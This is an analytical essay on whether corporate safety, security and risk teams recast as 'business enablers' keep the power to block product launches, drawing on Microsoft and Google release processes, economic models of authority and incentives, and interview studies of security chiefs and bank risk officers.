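# Do safety teams recast as business enablers keep the power to block launches?

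## What it means to block a launch, and what "business enabler" means

Large companies have control functions, which are departments that check what other departments decide. Security, risk, compliance and quality are the older examples, and AI developers have added safety teams. Control functions have long had a reputation as gatekeepers, but many companies now describe them as business enablers, whose stated job is to help the business reach its goals safely rather than to approve or refuse. The question is whether a team with that job can still stop the release of a product or an AI model.

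Some safety teams can keep the power to block launches after being recast as business enablers, and the description matters less than the arrangements around it, though both claims are still to be tested. The arrangements that seem to matter are whether a launch has to wait for the team's signature, who can overrule the team and with what consequences, and what happens afterwards to people who object. Many teams were probably weak on all these points before anyone called them enablers. A company can also rename a team without changing its written powers, or leave those powers in the rulebook and ignore them.

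### How a launch decision runs

Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a 2012 chapter of its Security Development Lifecycle, contains an unusually complete set of release rules. The chapter is no longer current, and Microsoft warned at the time that it was not the exact process for every product, but it is still a good model because it covers every role in the release decision.

The product team proposes the release and submits its paperwork by a due date. A security adviser from outside the team then reviews the threat models, the bugs the team has put off and the results of the security tools. The review takes from a few days to six weeks. If the team cannot meet a requirement, it asks for an exception, which the adviser grants if the risk is tolerable. The adviser then certifies the product, with or without exceptions. If the two sides cannot agree, the project "cannot be released", and the team must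 fix what it can or take the dispute to higher management. That is typically the head of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy, who may decide to ship anyway.

A release gate is a step that a product must pass before launch. An override is a decision by a higher authority to launch despite the control function's objection. The default is what happens if nobody signs, which at Microsoft meant that the product waited.

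Defaults are easy to overlook. The US Constitution has both kinds for a bill that the president neither signs nor returns. After ten days, the bill becomes law if Congress is in session but dies if Congress has adjourned. *Presidential Vetoes* explains that Congress cannot override the second outcome, known as a "pocket veto".

Launches can also be blocked by default even when the control function has no veto. US federal agencies may not run a computer system until a senior management official has signed an authorization, according to NIST (2021), the US standards institute. The signer cannot be the system's owner and cannot delegate the decision, but weighs mission and business needs along with the risk. The agency's security staff supply the assessment, and only the signer can accept the risk.

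Google's arrangement, at least around 2020, was looser. In *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability*, Adkins, Valchev and colleagues write that when a product team and a security reviewer could not agree, the security team escalated the dispute to two senior leaders, one from each side, who negotiated a compromise or picked one side's option. This process guarantees the reviewer a hearing but doesn't settle what happens to the launch date while the two leaders disagree.

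People use "veto" loosely for several different powers, which are worth keeping apart.

| Power | What its holder can do | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal veto | Refuse under a written right, so that the launch cannot lawfully or procedurally go ahead | A joint account that needs two signatures: either holder can leave the cheque unsigned |
| Effective veto | Stop the launch in practice, even when senior managers want it | A cook with no official say over the menu, whose refusal to make a dish takes it off |
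| Right to delay | Hold the launch for a time but not for good | A neighbour whose objection to a building plan forces a hearing next month |
| Right to escalate | Send the dispute to someone more senior, who decides | A shop assistant who doubts a refund and calls the manager |
| Right to advise | Give an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore | A friend who reads a job contract and warns against signing |

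These boundaries depend on circumstances. A right to delay a launch matters much more when the date can't move. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* opens with the example of a site that tracked Father Christmas across the world, for which a week's delay would have amounted to cancellation. A formal veto may be worth nothing if executives routinely override it. Economists similarly distinguish formal from real authority. Microsoft's adviser held a formal veto that executives could override, so its effectiveness depended on how often they did.

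### Where control functions sit

The standard description of these departments is the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published in 2013 as the Three Lines of Defense. The first line is the managers who run the business and own its risks. The second line is the functions that oversee those risks, such as compliance, security and risk management. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board. A safety or security team that reviews launches normally belongs to the second line.

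The official description of the second line has softened. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the governance writer Norman Marks traces the change from "oversight" in 2013 to expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. He approves, because he sees risk staff as people who help managers decide. He attributes the change to the latest revision, but the IIA's 2020 paper already had that wording. That paper doesn't include a power to refuse among the second line's duties. The IIA treats the second line as part of management and "never fully independent" of it, whatever the reporting lines. It accepts, though, that a chief risk officer may report directly to the board, and notes that the law requires such arrangements at some regulated financial institutions.

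On 8 July 2026, the IIA replaced the 2020 paper with a new *Statement of Position*. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, summarizes the second line's role as giving guidance and challenge "in support of management". IANS Research's *How to Apply the Three Lines of Defense* (2025) goes further and recommends thinking of the second line as a "translation and consultation service". The model does not give the security team a veto, so a company that wants its team to have one has to add it.

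### From "department of no" to enabler

The change of name was a response to two reputations. Staff who protect buildings and people complained of a "guns, guards, and gates" image, and staff who protect computers were known as the "department of no". In 2019, ASIS International, the professional association for the first group, published a guideline that urged security managers to become partners of the business. ASIS took the term "business enabler" from that guideline for its later research. At about the same time, Google's security staff argued that a "culture of no" makes a company stagnate.

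The reasons people give are mostly about timing. A 2025 article from ISACA, an association of IT audit and security professionals, describes a familiar meeting in which a product team presents something promising, partners are ready, and only then does someone ask whether security has signed off. Managers expect friction from the security chief, so they put off the conversation until the chief can only refuse. The refusal confirms their expectation, and next time they come even later or find a workaround. The article adds that security chiefs often have no part in the important decisions but are blamed after an incident, which makes "no" the safe answer. It also cites a Heidrick & Struggles survey in which only 14% of security leaders came from product, engineering or design.

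The most widespread complaint is that people work around controls. The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *Cybersecurity*, calls the enabler idea relatively new in the field and defends it by arguing that people find ways around burdens. Engineers at Google likewise sidestepped launch review steps they thought too burdensome, especially under deadline, and Google at times made up to 70 launches a week. The reviewers responded by pruning their checklist (at one point a new question needed a vice president's approval) and by working with the owners of slow approval steps to automate common cases. On paper, at least, this team could be both enabler and gatekeeper. It coached developers and mediated between departments, but it also acted "as gatekeepers" and signed off on launches it judged safe.

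People who describe safety teams as business enablers favour examples like App Engine, a Google platform designed to run code written by strangers. Adkins and colleagues say the security team could have judged it too risky, but instead worked with product engineers to build layers of protection, and the product launched. This account comes from the people who did the work, and we can't learn from it what would have happened if the protections hadn't satisfied the security team.

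The best figures on how widely security is seen as a business enabler come from ASIS International's *Understanding the Evolving Role of Security* (2025). ASIS surveyed security professionals in November and December 2024; 728 people answered at least part of the questionnaire and 539 finished it. Asked what security was in practice, 61% said mostly or primarily a key business enabler, 29% said both an enabler and a cost center, and 10% said a cost center. While 55% said security had shifted towards being an enabler over the previous two years, fewer (49%) thought top executives saw it as one.

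ASIS promoted the survey mainly to its own members and customers, and Security Management's *ASIS Research Aims to Measure Security's Evolving Business Role*, the association's own write-up, acknowledges that this could introduce bias. The reported margin of error of about four points doesn't account for that bias. Resolver, which sells risk and security software, sponsored the work. Many respondents protect premises and people rather than oversee software releases. The bigger problem is that ASIS asked respondents to choose between "enabler" and "cost center", and managers might choose "enabler" whether or not they could halt a project.

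ASIS also found that people who said their executives saw security as an enabler were more likely to say that their organisation had become better at anticipating trouble (79% against 45%). The same people answered both questions, so a general tendency to answer positively could produce that pattern on its own. More than half of respondents also said that other departments had an easier time getting projects and resources approved, which is hard to reconcile with a large gain in security's influence.

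### Three rival claims

If enablers turn out to stop few launches, there are at least three explanations.

One possibility is that the new role removes an existing veto. Documents should then show an old rule that a product can't launch without security's signature, and a newer rule that the product team need only consult security. Microsoft's documents don't fit this pattern. A later page, *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment*, still describes the reviews of its online services as a final check before approval for release, with both a security and a privacy manager verifying each task. This evidence is limited to one company's documents and doesn't show how it applies them.

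Another is reluctance. The safety team keeps its formal veto, but its members stop using it because their job is now to find ways for launches to go ahead. The written rules would not change, so only the team's behaviour could show the difference.

The remaining claim is that security teams seldom had a veto to lose. Venture in Security's *Security is not the department of "No"*, a 2025 essay from a newsletter on the security industry, argues this at length. It grants that security teams refuse minor requests, such as a browser extension or direct access to a live server. But once a refusal would threaten a quarterly revenue target or the date of an important feature, product and sales executives decide and security advises. According to the essay, people who say "enabler" usually mean that security has no authority to block and must make the chosen path as safe as the budget allows. The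 essay's explanation is that security failures cost money but rarely put companies out of business (it cites a running count of fewer than 30 that closed after an incident), so executives who take larger risks every week won't stop a launch over this one.

The essay allows for exceptions. At large cryptocurrency exchanges such as Coinbase and Binance, where a theft could end the business, security teams can delay products and shape plans. In healthcare and finance, they can say no because regulators and auditors are watching, though they often share that power with lawyers and compliance staff. The essay also says that security chiefs at the exchanges are among the least likely to abuse their power. They may be reluctant to use it, or product teams may not propose products they know security will refuse.

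The essay's claim that security "never has been" a department of no seems too strong. Microsoft's 2012 rules gave a security adviser the power to hold up a release, and Google's launch engineers signed off on launches. The weaker claim, that security at most companies could not stop a launch the executives really wanted, is plausible, but it rests on one writer's experience. Interviews with security chiefs are a better test. Different accounts may also be right for different companies, since a bank may fit the reluctance story while an ordinary software firm never had a veto.

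### What would count as evidence

The number of blocked launches is a poor measure of a safety team's power to block them. Suppose three companies each launch a hundred products in a year and block none. At the first, everyone knows that a refusal would stand, so teams fix or drop their ten riskiest products before review. At the second, reviewers object to ten products and executives override every objection. At the third, reviewers remember earlier overrides and keep quiet. Only the first company has an effective veto, even though all three blocked the same number of launches.

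Vetoes by American presidents pose the same puzzle and are better documented. *Unlike Republican-Controlled Congresses, Congressional Democrats Defy Veto Threats*, which the White House published in November 2007, said that more than 140 veto threats made while Republicans held Congress had led to only one veto, because congressional leaders had settled the other disputes first. The White House was making a political point, but the pattern is what one would expect if Congress took the veto seriously. Veto threats are not rare, either. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* found them in 24% of the Bush administration's formal policy statements that it examined and in 48% of Obama's.

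Better evidence would include how many objections the control function raised, in writing or otherwise, and whether each launch then went ahead unchanged, went ahead with conditions, was delayed or was cancelled. A count of blocked launches would show zero for App Engine, even though security work changed the product a good deal.

The next measure is the share of objections that are overridden. For example, Congressional Research Service (2015) reports that Congress had overridden 110 of 1,500 regular vetoes, or 7.3%. The rate depends on which objections are counted. Including the 1,066 pocket vetoes, which Congress had no chance to override, would cut it to 4.3%. A low rate also doesn't prove that a reviewer is powerful, because a reviewer who objects only when sure of winning will never be overridden but will have very little power.

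The remaining question is whether the people who objected kept their jobs and were included in the next launch decision. Colleagues notice how objectors are treated, and this affects how many objections they raise the following year. Companies seldom publish any of this, so much of the usable evidence comes from interviews, official inquiries and disputes that became public. The most informative cases are those where a control function objected and senior managers wanted to launch anyway, because a team's agreement to a launch that everyone wanted doesn't show whether the team could have blocked it.

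## Why the change of role might weaken a veto, and why it might strengthen it

The main theories that bear on this question come from economists and sociologists who were trying to explain bosses, teachers, traders and schools, not renamed safety teams. The theories still give several reasons to expect a safety team's veto to weaken when the team is recast as an enabler, and some good reasons to expect it to strengthen.

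### Who has the information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board and may themselves rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

Their model has a boss and a subordinate, who must choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates. At least one project is bad enough that neither of them would pick blind. The boss learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and both can raise their chances by working harder. The subordinate then recommends the project he likes best. If the boss knows the facts, she picks her own favourite. If she doesn't, she accepts his recommendation, because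 on average it is better for her than doing nothing. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her investigation,

where B is what her favourite project is worth to her and α is the fraction of that value she can expect from his. Suppose she learns the facts 20% of the time and he learns them 90% of the time. She then makes 20% of the decisions and he makes 72%, while in the remaining 8% neither knows enough and nothing happens. She holds all the formal authority throughout.

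A safety reviewer with a formal veto is in the position of the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. The product team knows which bugs it put off and which tests it skipped. If the reviewer sees only a tidy summary two days before launch, her E is close to zero and her signature is a formality. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss investigates less when she has too many subordinates to watch and when the decision is urgent. If delay is costly enough, she approves without checking at all. Competition can make this worse. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) models financial firms that race each other to trading opportunities, where time pressure makes risk management more expensive. Firms that abandon it add to the pressure on the rest, so abandoning it can be rational for each firm even though the outcome is bad for all of them.

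Unlike the boss, who rubber-stamps because she would rather have the subordinate's project than none, a safety reviewer may well prefer no launch to an unexamined one. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the plausible projects would do harm, a boss who knows nothing can still refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful one. This is a good argument for making launches wait by default until the reviewer signs off. This works only if the reviewer can check the evidence, which is easier for a list of unpatched bugs than for a judgement about how people will misuse a product.

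A team with no veto can also have real authority. In the model, a boss follows a subordinate who knows much more than she does and whose aims are not too far from hers. An executive who can override everybody is in the boss's position, and is usually busy. A safety team that executives regard as an ally may therefore settle launch decisions with only a right to advise. But the product team advises the same executive, who probably understands the revenue forecast better than the threat model.

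So far the theory gives no reason to think that enablers know less than gatekeepers, and they probably know more, since people invite them to more meetings. But they depend on those invitations. If a product team can choose when to involve the reviewer and what to show her, every refusal puts her future access at risk, and she may start to refuse less often for that reason alone. The model doesn't cover this, but it follows easily from the idea that information brings control. A reviewer who can read the code and run her own tests without asking faces much less of this risk.

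### What the team's targets reward

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Their opening example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

A worker with limited attention spends it where another hour earns the most. If an extra hour on the unmeasurable task earns nothing, even a small bonus for the measurable task draws attention away from the unmeasurable one. The best contract may then be a flat wage, even when the employer can measure one task well. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home builder whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose care is not. The proof assumes that the job is worthless without some care and that the builder will do some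 work without a bonus.

This problem is severe for safety teams because a company can count completed reviews, measure the days each one took and ask product managers how satisfied they were, but it can't easily count the harms that didn't happen. If a team's new role as an enabler comes with targets for turnaround and satisfaction, the model implies that the team will come to favour speed, even if everyone in it is honest and competent. A gatekeeper with the same targets would do the same. Calling the team an enabler matters only if it changes how the team is evaluated. It probably does, because the business will tend to evaluate a team whose job is to help it.

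The model's remedy is to give one employee the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another employee the rest, with weaker ones. A company could put engineers who help product teams in one group, with turnaround targets, and the people who sign off on launches in another, on flat pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that they exaggerate how freely an employer can divide tasks, and safety work may be hard to divide because an engineer who has spent a month helping to build a login system already knows where it is weak.

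That example suggests that the main question is whether the tasks compete for the worker's effort. The drift towards speed occurs when they do, but when doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measurable one can help both. People who favour enablers are in effect assuming that helping a product team makes it easier to judge its product. Helping surely gives safety staff more knowledge of the product, but it less obviously gives them more time to review it or makes them more willing to condemn a design they helped to draw.

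The reviewer's own stake in the launch also matters. *Financial Risk Management*, by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, models a trader who picks one of two assets and a risk manager who approves or refuses the purchase. Both see a signal of which asset is more likely to pay off, but the trader earns more if the riskier one succeeds and so is tempted to pick it regardless of the signal. The manager is useful mainly because the trader anticipates a refusal and proposes the better asset from the start.

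An invented example shows how fragile this is. Suppose the signal favours the safer asset and is right 70% of the time, and the manager's chance of approving an asset is proportional to his expected gain from it. With no manager, the trader picks the safer asset unless success with the riskier one pays her more than 2.3 times as much. Adding a manager who earns the same from either success raises that limit to 5.4 times. If the manager earns three times as much when the riskier asset succeeds, the limit falls to 1.8, so the firm would do better without him. Landier and colleagues add that a trader can weaken the check by offering the manager a career on the trading side. Safety reviewers who share in launch bonuses, or hope to become product managers, have the same conflict.

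### Reviews for show

The economic models assume that the company wants the check to work, but Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, do not. They argue that organisations adopt many departments and procedures because laws, courts, professions and public opinion treat them as signs of a responsible organisation. Their examples include safety departments, which organisations value "whether or not these units contribute measurably" to output. Such departments make an organisation look legitimate, which helps it raise money and survive.

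General rules fit particular jobs badly, and strict inspection slows the work and exposes failures that the organisation would rather not publicise. So the organisation keeps its official structure but lets the actual work depart from it. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling, and it does not require bad faith. Goals become vague, data on results disappear and inspection becomes ceremonial. Staff settle problems informally, and the organisation comes to prize the ability to get along with people.

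A decoupled launch review would have forms, meetings and signatures, but the launch would never depend on them. The enabler role suits such a review because its goal is broad and its main skill is getting along with people. But a gatekeeper can be just as ceremonial, and a veto that nobody uses may reassure outsiders more than an adviser would. Where the veto is only ceremonial, calling the team an enabler might be more honest.

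Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mostly where outsiders find the output hard to judge. Schools are their main example, while car makers can decouple less because customers can inspect each car. Software safety is more like schooling than car making in this respect, and researchers have since used interviews to describe decoupling in AI ethics work. But Meyer and Rowan's essay is a theory with illustrations, and they take no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall.

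### Why an enabler might be stronger

The best case for enablers begins with what product teams choose to reveal. Aghion and Tirole extend their model so that the subordinate can tell the boss something early that makes her own investigation easier, which raises the chance that she will learn enough to take over the decision. He talks if β, the fraction of his benefit that he would keep if she got her way, is greater than e, his own chance of learning the facts. If she stays ignorant, e is also his chance of getting his way.

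If a product team has a 60% chance of working out its preferred plan, it keeps quiet when a gatekeeper's favoured outcome would leave it with 30% of what it wanted, but shares what it knows when an enabler's fixes would leave it with 80%. In this model, a subordinate whom nobody can overrule always gains by talking. That is an argument for abolishing the veto, though Aghion and Tirole doubt that the result would hold under more realistic assumptions. The team's candour depends on what it expects the reviewer to want, so a friendly manner won't produce candour if the team still expects to lose most of its product.

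Information is also worth more when it arrives early. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who can stop a project after it has begun, but only at a cost, and so steps in only when carrying on would lose more. Suppose a flaw has an expected cost of $2 million. At the design stage, a fix might cost $50,000, and nobody would argue. In launch week, the fix might mean a delay that costs $3 million, and a sensible executive could decide to ship. The reviewer hardly needs her formal powers at the design stage, though they are the same as in launch week.

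A safety team can also build credibility by seldom refusing. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without a formal model, that a patient boss who deals with many subordinates over time benefits from a reputation for overruling them only when a project would do real damage, because they keep working hard on everything else. By the same logic, executives should take notice when a team that has helped 99 products launch objects to the hundredth, though they might reasonably discount a team that objects to 40 of them. Some risk managers have gained this kind of informal influence through the tools they made for executives.

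This argument is much stronger for an enabler that keeps a veto in reserve than for one that has given it up. The patient boss could overrule her subordinates at any time, and everybody knows it. A safety team that has never been able to stop anything can't earn a reputation for restraint, because nobody can tell its restraint from weakness.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company plans ten dangerous launches. Seven have problems engineers can fix, and the other three have to be stopped to prevent harm. A gatekeeper hears about half of the dangerous launches, because product teams avoid it, and gets the fix or stops the launch in 80% of those cases. An enabler hears about 90%. It gets 90% of the fixes it asks for but stops only 10% of the launches it tries to stop. The third team in the table has the enabler's access and the gatekeeper's success rate at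 stopping launches. In the last column, an unfixable harm counts as ten times as bad as a fixable one.

| Team | Fixable harms averted | Unfixable harms averted | All harms averted | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | 2.80 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 14.80 |
| Enabler | 5.67 | 0.27 | 5.94 | 8.37 |
| Enabler's access, 80% success at stopping | 5.67 | 2.16 | 7.83 | 27.27 |

The enabler averts about 50% more harms than the gatekeeper but does much worse when harms are weighted by severity. A safety team's access and its power to stop a launch are separate, and a company can increase one while reducing the other. If the company reports only the number of problems its safety team helped to fix, the move from gatekeeper to enabler will look like a clear success.

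The ranking of the first two teams depends heavily on severity and on the enabler's success rate. The enabler would win if unfixable harms were less than about 3.1 times as bad as fixable ones, or if only one of the ten launches were unfixable, even at the original weight of ten. It would draw level if its success rate rose from 10% to about 34%. The gatekeeper's limited knowledge of launches matters less, because it would stay ahead unless it heard about fewer than about 29% of the dangerous ones.

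The third team's score depends on a more doubtful assumption, that product teams would be as candid with reviewers who can stop them as with reviewers who can't. The condition for candour in Aghion and Tirole's model suggests they would be less candid. But the third team is better at getting fixes, so it would still beat the gatekeeper even if it heard about only half of the dangerous launches. It would be worse if product teams told the reviewer about nearly everything except the three launches she would want to stop, which are the ones they have most reason to hide. The example also ignores what is lost when safe launches are blocked, so it overstates how well both teams with a strong veto do.

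### Predictions

These arguments lead to different expectations about real companies. Counts of blocked launches can mislead, so other measures of influence would help to test those expectations. Aghion and Tirole suggest finding out whom others in the organisation try to win over. For a safety team, that would mean asking whether product managers seek it out before committing to a launch date.

- If enablers gain candour, product teams should contact them earlier than they contact gatekeepers, and should volunteer problems that the reviewers would otherwise have missed. This should hold for the worst problems as well as the easy ones.
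- If control follows information, reviewers who can run their own tests should win more disputes than reviewers who rely on the product team's summary, whatever either group is called. Both should let more through when deadlines tighten.
- If targets drive the drift towards speed, objections should fall after a company starts to grade reviewers on turnaround or on product managers' satisfaction. They should fall less where reviewers have flat pay and no prospect of a job in the business they review.
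- If reviews are decoupled from launches, a bad finding should make little difference to whether or when a product ships. Companies should add reviews mainly when outsiders demand them, and keep few records of the results.
- If enablers save up credibility, their rare refusals should stand even when senior managers badly want the launch. Executives who override those refusals as readily as a gatekeeper's would be strong evidence against the idea.

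## Interviews and field studies in security, risk and compliance departments

Security chiefs who call themselves business enablers seem to mean it. For *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*, Ruth, Rivera and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 chief information security officers, the executives in charge of a company's computer security, between June and September 2023. Fifteen were current officers and one was a former officer, and they worked in technology, finance, healthcare and higher education. All of them said their job was to help the organisation meet its business goals, such as launching products or raising revenue. "My job isn't to make us the most secure," said one, whose main aim was to help the chief executive. Another compared security to seatbelts, which allow cars to go faster.

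Ruth and colleagues argue that this went beyond how security chiefs presented themselves to the board and affected which risks they worried about, which fixes they attempted and how they judged their own success.

### Persuasion instead of orders

The security chiefs relied on engineering and IT teams to fix problems but rarely had direct authority over them, and a request from security could mean postponing work that would earn money. One chief said that people in the job "can't fix things". They could describe a risk and say whether they found it acceptable, but their role was mostly advisory because the board and other executives also had a say in whether the company took the risk.

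The chiefs made up for it with persuasion. One convinced developers that security work early in a project would save them time on emergencies later. Another stopped requiring regular password changes from staff who used a hardware security key. Some gave each division a security score, though this worked only where senior leaders enforced it. Chiefs who wanted money for a project sometimes led with a compliance requirement, because "you can't question it". This is the closest thing to a veto in the interviews, but the power belongs to the regulator or customer who set the requirement, and a chief can use it only when the requirement covers the danger in question.

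Some chiefs also limited their warnings so that colleagues wouldn't accuse them of crying wolf. One said that people act when someone practical tells them a problem is real. A safety team trying to build credibility by seldom refusing would behave the same way. But the chiefs were talking about getting work done, such as installing a patch, which usually costs the business far less than canceling a launch.

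### Launches stopped and risks accepted

Ruth and colleagues report no launch that a security chief stopped. In the nearest case, a company rushed a human resources application into use, and the security team heard about it only once it was live. The chief then asked why it was emailing passwords in plain text and had no second login check. The company's process called for involving the IT department and testing the application on a varied group of staff, but nobody had followed it. A written veto would have made no difference, because the people launching the application skipped the step at which security could have used it.

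The paper doesn't describe a chief who objected to a launch and lost, either. It often mentions accepted risks, but the chief had usually agreed to them. One chief decided against restricting which programs staff could run, an effective defence against attacks, because administering it was "nearly impossible". Another described discussions with the board about taking a computer security risk to reduce another kind of risk, such as a risk to patients. A third thought a perfect security rating was a bad sign, because the company was probably overspending and might be "blocking the business".

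A security chief who regards blocking as a symptom of bad management probably won't block much. This fits equally well with the idea that enablers keep a veto but grow reluctant to use it and with the claim that they never had one. Comparing these chiefs with those of an earlier period might show which explanation is right, but the interviews cover a single summer.

Some security chiefs judged their programmes by business results, asking whether the company was making money or security was helping it to sell more. One admitted being unable to count the incidents that good practice had prevented, and tracked progress on major projects instead. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people rewarded for measurable results neglect work that can't be measured. These chiefs seem to have adopted their measures partly by choice, so paying them a fixed salary might not be enough to remove the bias towards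 measurable results.

The sample is small and entirely American, and the researchers found some of the chiefs through their own contacts or other participants. Ruth and colleagues acknowledge that the chiefs, who were describing themselves, may have left out practices that reflected badly on their companies. The interviews also focused on risks, priorities and obstacles rather than release decisions. The 16 chiefs averaged 6.5 years in the role, or about 104 years combined, so even one blocked launch per chief every five years would have produced about twenty cases. The paper reports none, which may mean that such cases are rare or that the interviewers didn't ask about them.

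Ruth and colleagues review earlier interview studies that also suggest security chiefs have limited standing. In one, chiefs struggled to get other executives and the board to take them seriously. Another compared the chief to a soothsayer whose audience cannot judge the predictions.

### Two kinds of business partner in banks

A bank's chief risk officer can be expected to have more power than a security chief, because regulators require banks to measure their risks and hold capital against them. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes studied fifteen large international banks through surveys and more than fifty interviews between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the financial crisis. At eight of the banks, the chief risk officer was heavily involved in strategy. These eight understood the role of "business partner" in two ways.

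Four were strategic advisers, veterans who relied on their experience of what goes wrong, treated the bank's risk models as rough guides and challenged the assumptions in business plans. The other four were strategic controllers, who modeled the risks in every part of the bank and persuaded executives to use the results to judge performance and allocate money.

A strategic controller can discourage a risky business without refusing anything. Suppose a trading desk earns $50 million a year, and the bank uses models to calculate that it needs $300 million in reserve to survive the desk's worst plausible losses. If the bank charges the desk 10% a year for that reserve, the desk's profit falls to $20 million. Its managers may then choose safer trades, especially if their bonuses depend on the lower figure. But they can also keep making the same trades, and if the models underestimate the danger,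 the charge will be too small to deter them.

An adviser has to persuade others each time, although Mikes includes lending limits among the adviser's tools, and a limit can stop a deal. She rated the officers' involvement by whether they looked for emerging risks, examined proposed acquisitions, advised other departments and took part in board-level decisions. One played a pivotal part in a decision to enter the Chinese market. This evidence shows that the officers were present when the bank made important decisions, but not what happened when they disagreed.

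Mikes warned that too much emphasis on advice "might weaken [the risk function's] policing capability" and, conversely, that a risk officer who leans too heavily on regulators may lose credibility as a partner. Her study doesn't test either warning, and she thought it too early to say which of the banks had come through the crisis best. The highly involved risk officers commonly handed routine measurement and reporting to another senior officer, which resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of dividing up the tasks. But they did so to free their own time for strategy, not to protect anyone's independence.

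### Influence without a veto

The interviews in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) give more detail about where decisions were made. Mikes conducted 75 interviews at two banks between 2001 and 2005, and 53 at five others between 2006 and 2010. The banks have invented names, but the same remark by a risk officer appears in both papers, so at least one of the banks is probably also among the fifteen, and the two studies are not independent evidence.

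| Bank | Main source of the risk function's influence | Power over a risky decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser Bank | A charge for risk in each unit's performance figures | Makes risky business look less profitable |
| Bank A | Automated decision rules and monthly reports on expected losses | Informs the board, which decides |
| Bank B | Yearly risk limits for each division, which the board approves | Caps measured risk but has no say in strategy |
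| Bank C | Bank-wide risk totals and a daily list of the nine largest positions | Alerts the board |
| Goethebank | Control of the agenda of the board's monthly risk committee | Puts dangers in front of the board |
| Bank D | Questions about capital at quarterly reviews | Argues against rapid growth |
| Bank E | Sign-off on each deal | Can refuse |

All seven of these functions had some influence, but only Bank E's had a clear power to refuse individual deals. Bank B's function lacked that power even though its chief risk officer reported directly to the chief executive and helped to set the agenda of the bank's capital and risk committee. Executives discussed strategy outside that committee. After Bank B made heavy losses in the financial crisis, its director of risk methods told Mikes that he had neither made nor suggested the decisions behind them, "because it's not my job".

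A head of market risk used almost the same words about individual deals several years earlier. Mikes (2005), in *Enterprise risk management in action*, describes him at a bank she calls BWT, which appears to be Goethebank under another name. He saw his team as providing a service to the traders, with whom it shared offices. When the team introduced a new way of measuring the risk of hedge fund products, measured risk fell by about half and the traders were delighted. The team had reasons to think the new method was better, and its head still worried about dangers the model left out. But a risk team that shares offices with the traders and sees itself as serving them may find it easier to adopt a method they like than one they hate.

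Mikes also saw a chart at BWT that showed the risk limit for these products rising in step with the risk. The chief risk officer said that this was only a sub-limit, and that the bank had never exceeded the overall limit set by the board. The sub-limit was evidently negotiable, while the board's limit may have been firm. But he also described the board's limit as relatively large, and nobody can tell whether it would stop traders until they reach it.

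One division of the bank then lost so much money in 2002 that the whole group suffered. The chief risk officer said his staff had known the risk and presented it to senior managers and the board. "We just did not do anything about it or not fast enough," he said. This complicates the idea that control follows information, since the board had the information and did not act in time. He doesn't say anyone in the risk function asked for the position to be cut, so this isn't clearly an override.

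The loss did strengthen the division's risk function. Its new chief risk officer chose topics for the management committee and made business managers present them in front of the chief executive. He said his role was "not to be a nice guy" and that nobody refused when he scheduled a topic. He could therefore decide which risks executives had to discuss, but they still decided what to do about them.

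### What happened to people who objected

The fullest account of a dispute comes from Fraser Bank. In the 1990s, its central risk team concluded that some business units were taking more risk than their figures showed, and proposed a new method that would charge them for it. The unit with the fastest growth and the largest profit objected to its share. According to Mikes, the argument lasted two years. The unit's experts attacked the method as peculiar to the bank and accused the head of the risk team of pursuing a personal "vendetta". He had presented the method at industry conferences as leading edge and could not believe that he was losing. He and his team eventually left the bank.

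His successor came from the business unit that had defeated him. The successor asked for a steering group that included the most powerful units, and the group settled on a method close to the industry average. It raised charges for every division, none of them radically, and everyone approved it in November 2002. Mikes considers this a success for the risk function, with some reason, because the charge became part of how the bank measured performance and set pay. To gain that lasting influence, the function accepted a smaller charge on the fastest-growing unit than it wanted.

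Two other people in these case studies lost similar disputes and left. At Goethebank, the head of the equivalent team wanted the bank to judge its units by their risk, but the strategy and control department refused to give up its own accounting measures. At Fraser, the director of risk reporting wanted the freedom of a "medieval licensed jester" to question decisions before executives made them. He told Mikes that his was not "a toothsome risk function", and he left after a reorganisation sidelined him further. None of the three seems to have been fired, and people change jobs for many reasons. But colleagues who watched them leave could reasonably have concluded that persistent objection could damage a career.

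These disputes were about how to measure risk, and nobody was asking to stop a particular product. But they show how a business unit can weaken a check without publicly overruling it, by questioning the reviewer's methods and motives and then helping to design the replacement.

Even a risk officer with good access may have influence that rises and falls with the economy. At Bank D, the chief risk officer questioned managers whose units were growing suspiciously fast, and those questions carried more weight during the financial crisis because the bank was short of capital. A colleague described "condition creep" during booms, when terms that were unthinkable two years earlier gradually become normal. He told Mikes that it was very hard for risk managers to be the first to call for restraint, because nobody rewards the head of a local business for being cautious. An effective veto ought to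 work in good times too, since banks make most of their bad loans then.

### A bank where the risk function could refuse

Bank E made loans of close to a billion dollars to fast-growing companies in emerging markets. Its managers understood that one bad loan could destroy the bank, and they required the risk function to sign off on every deal. Executives may tolerate a veto more readily when the failure it guards against would ruin them too, as at the cryptocurrency exchanges in Venture in Security's essay.

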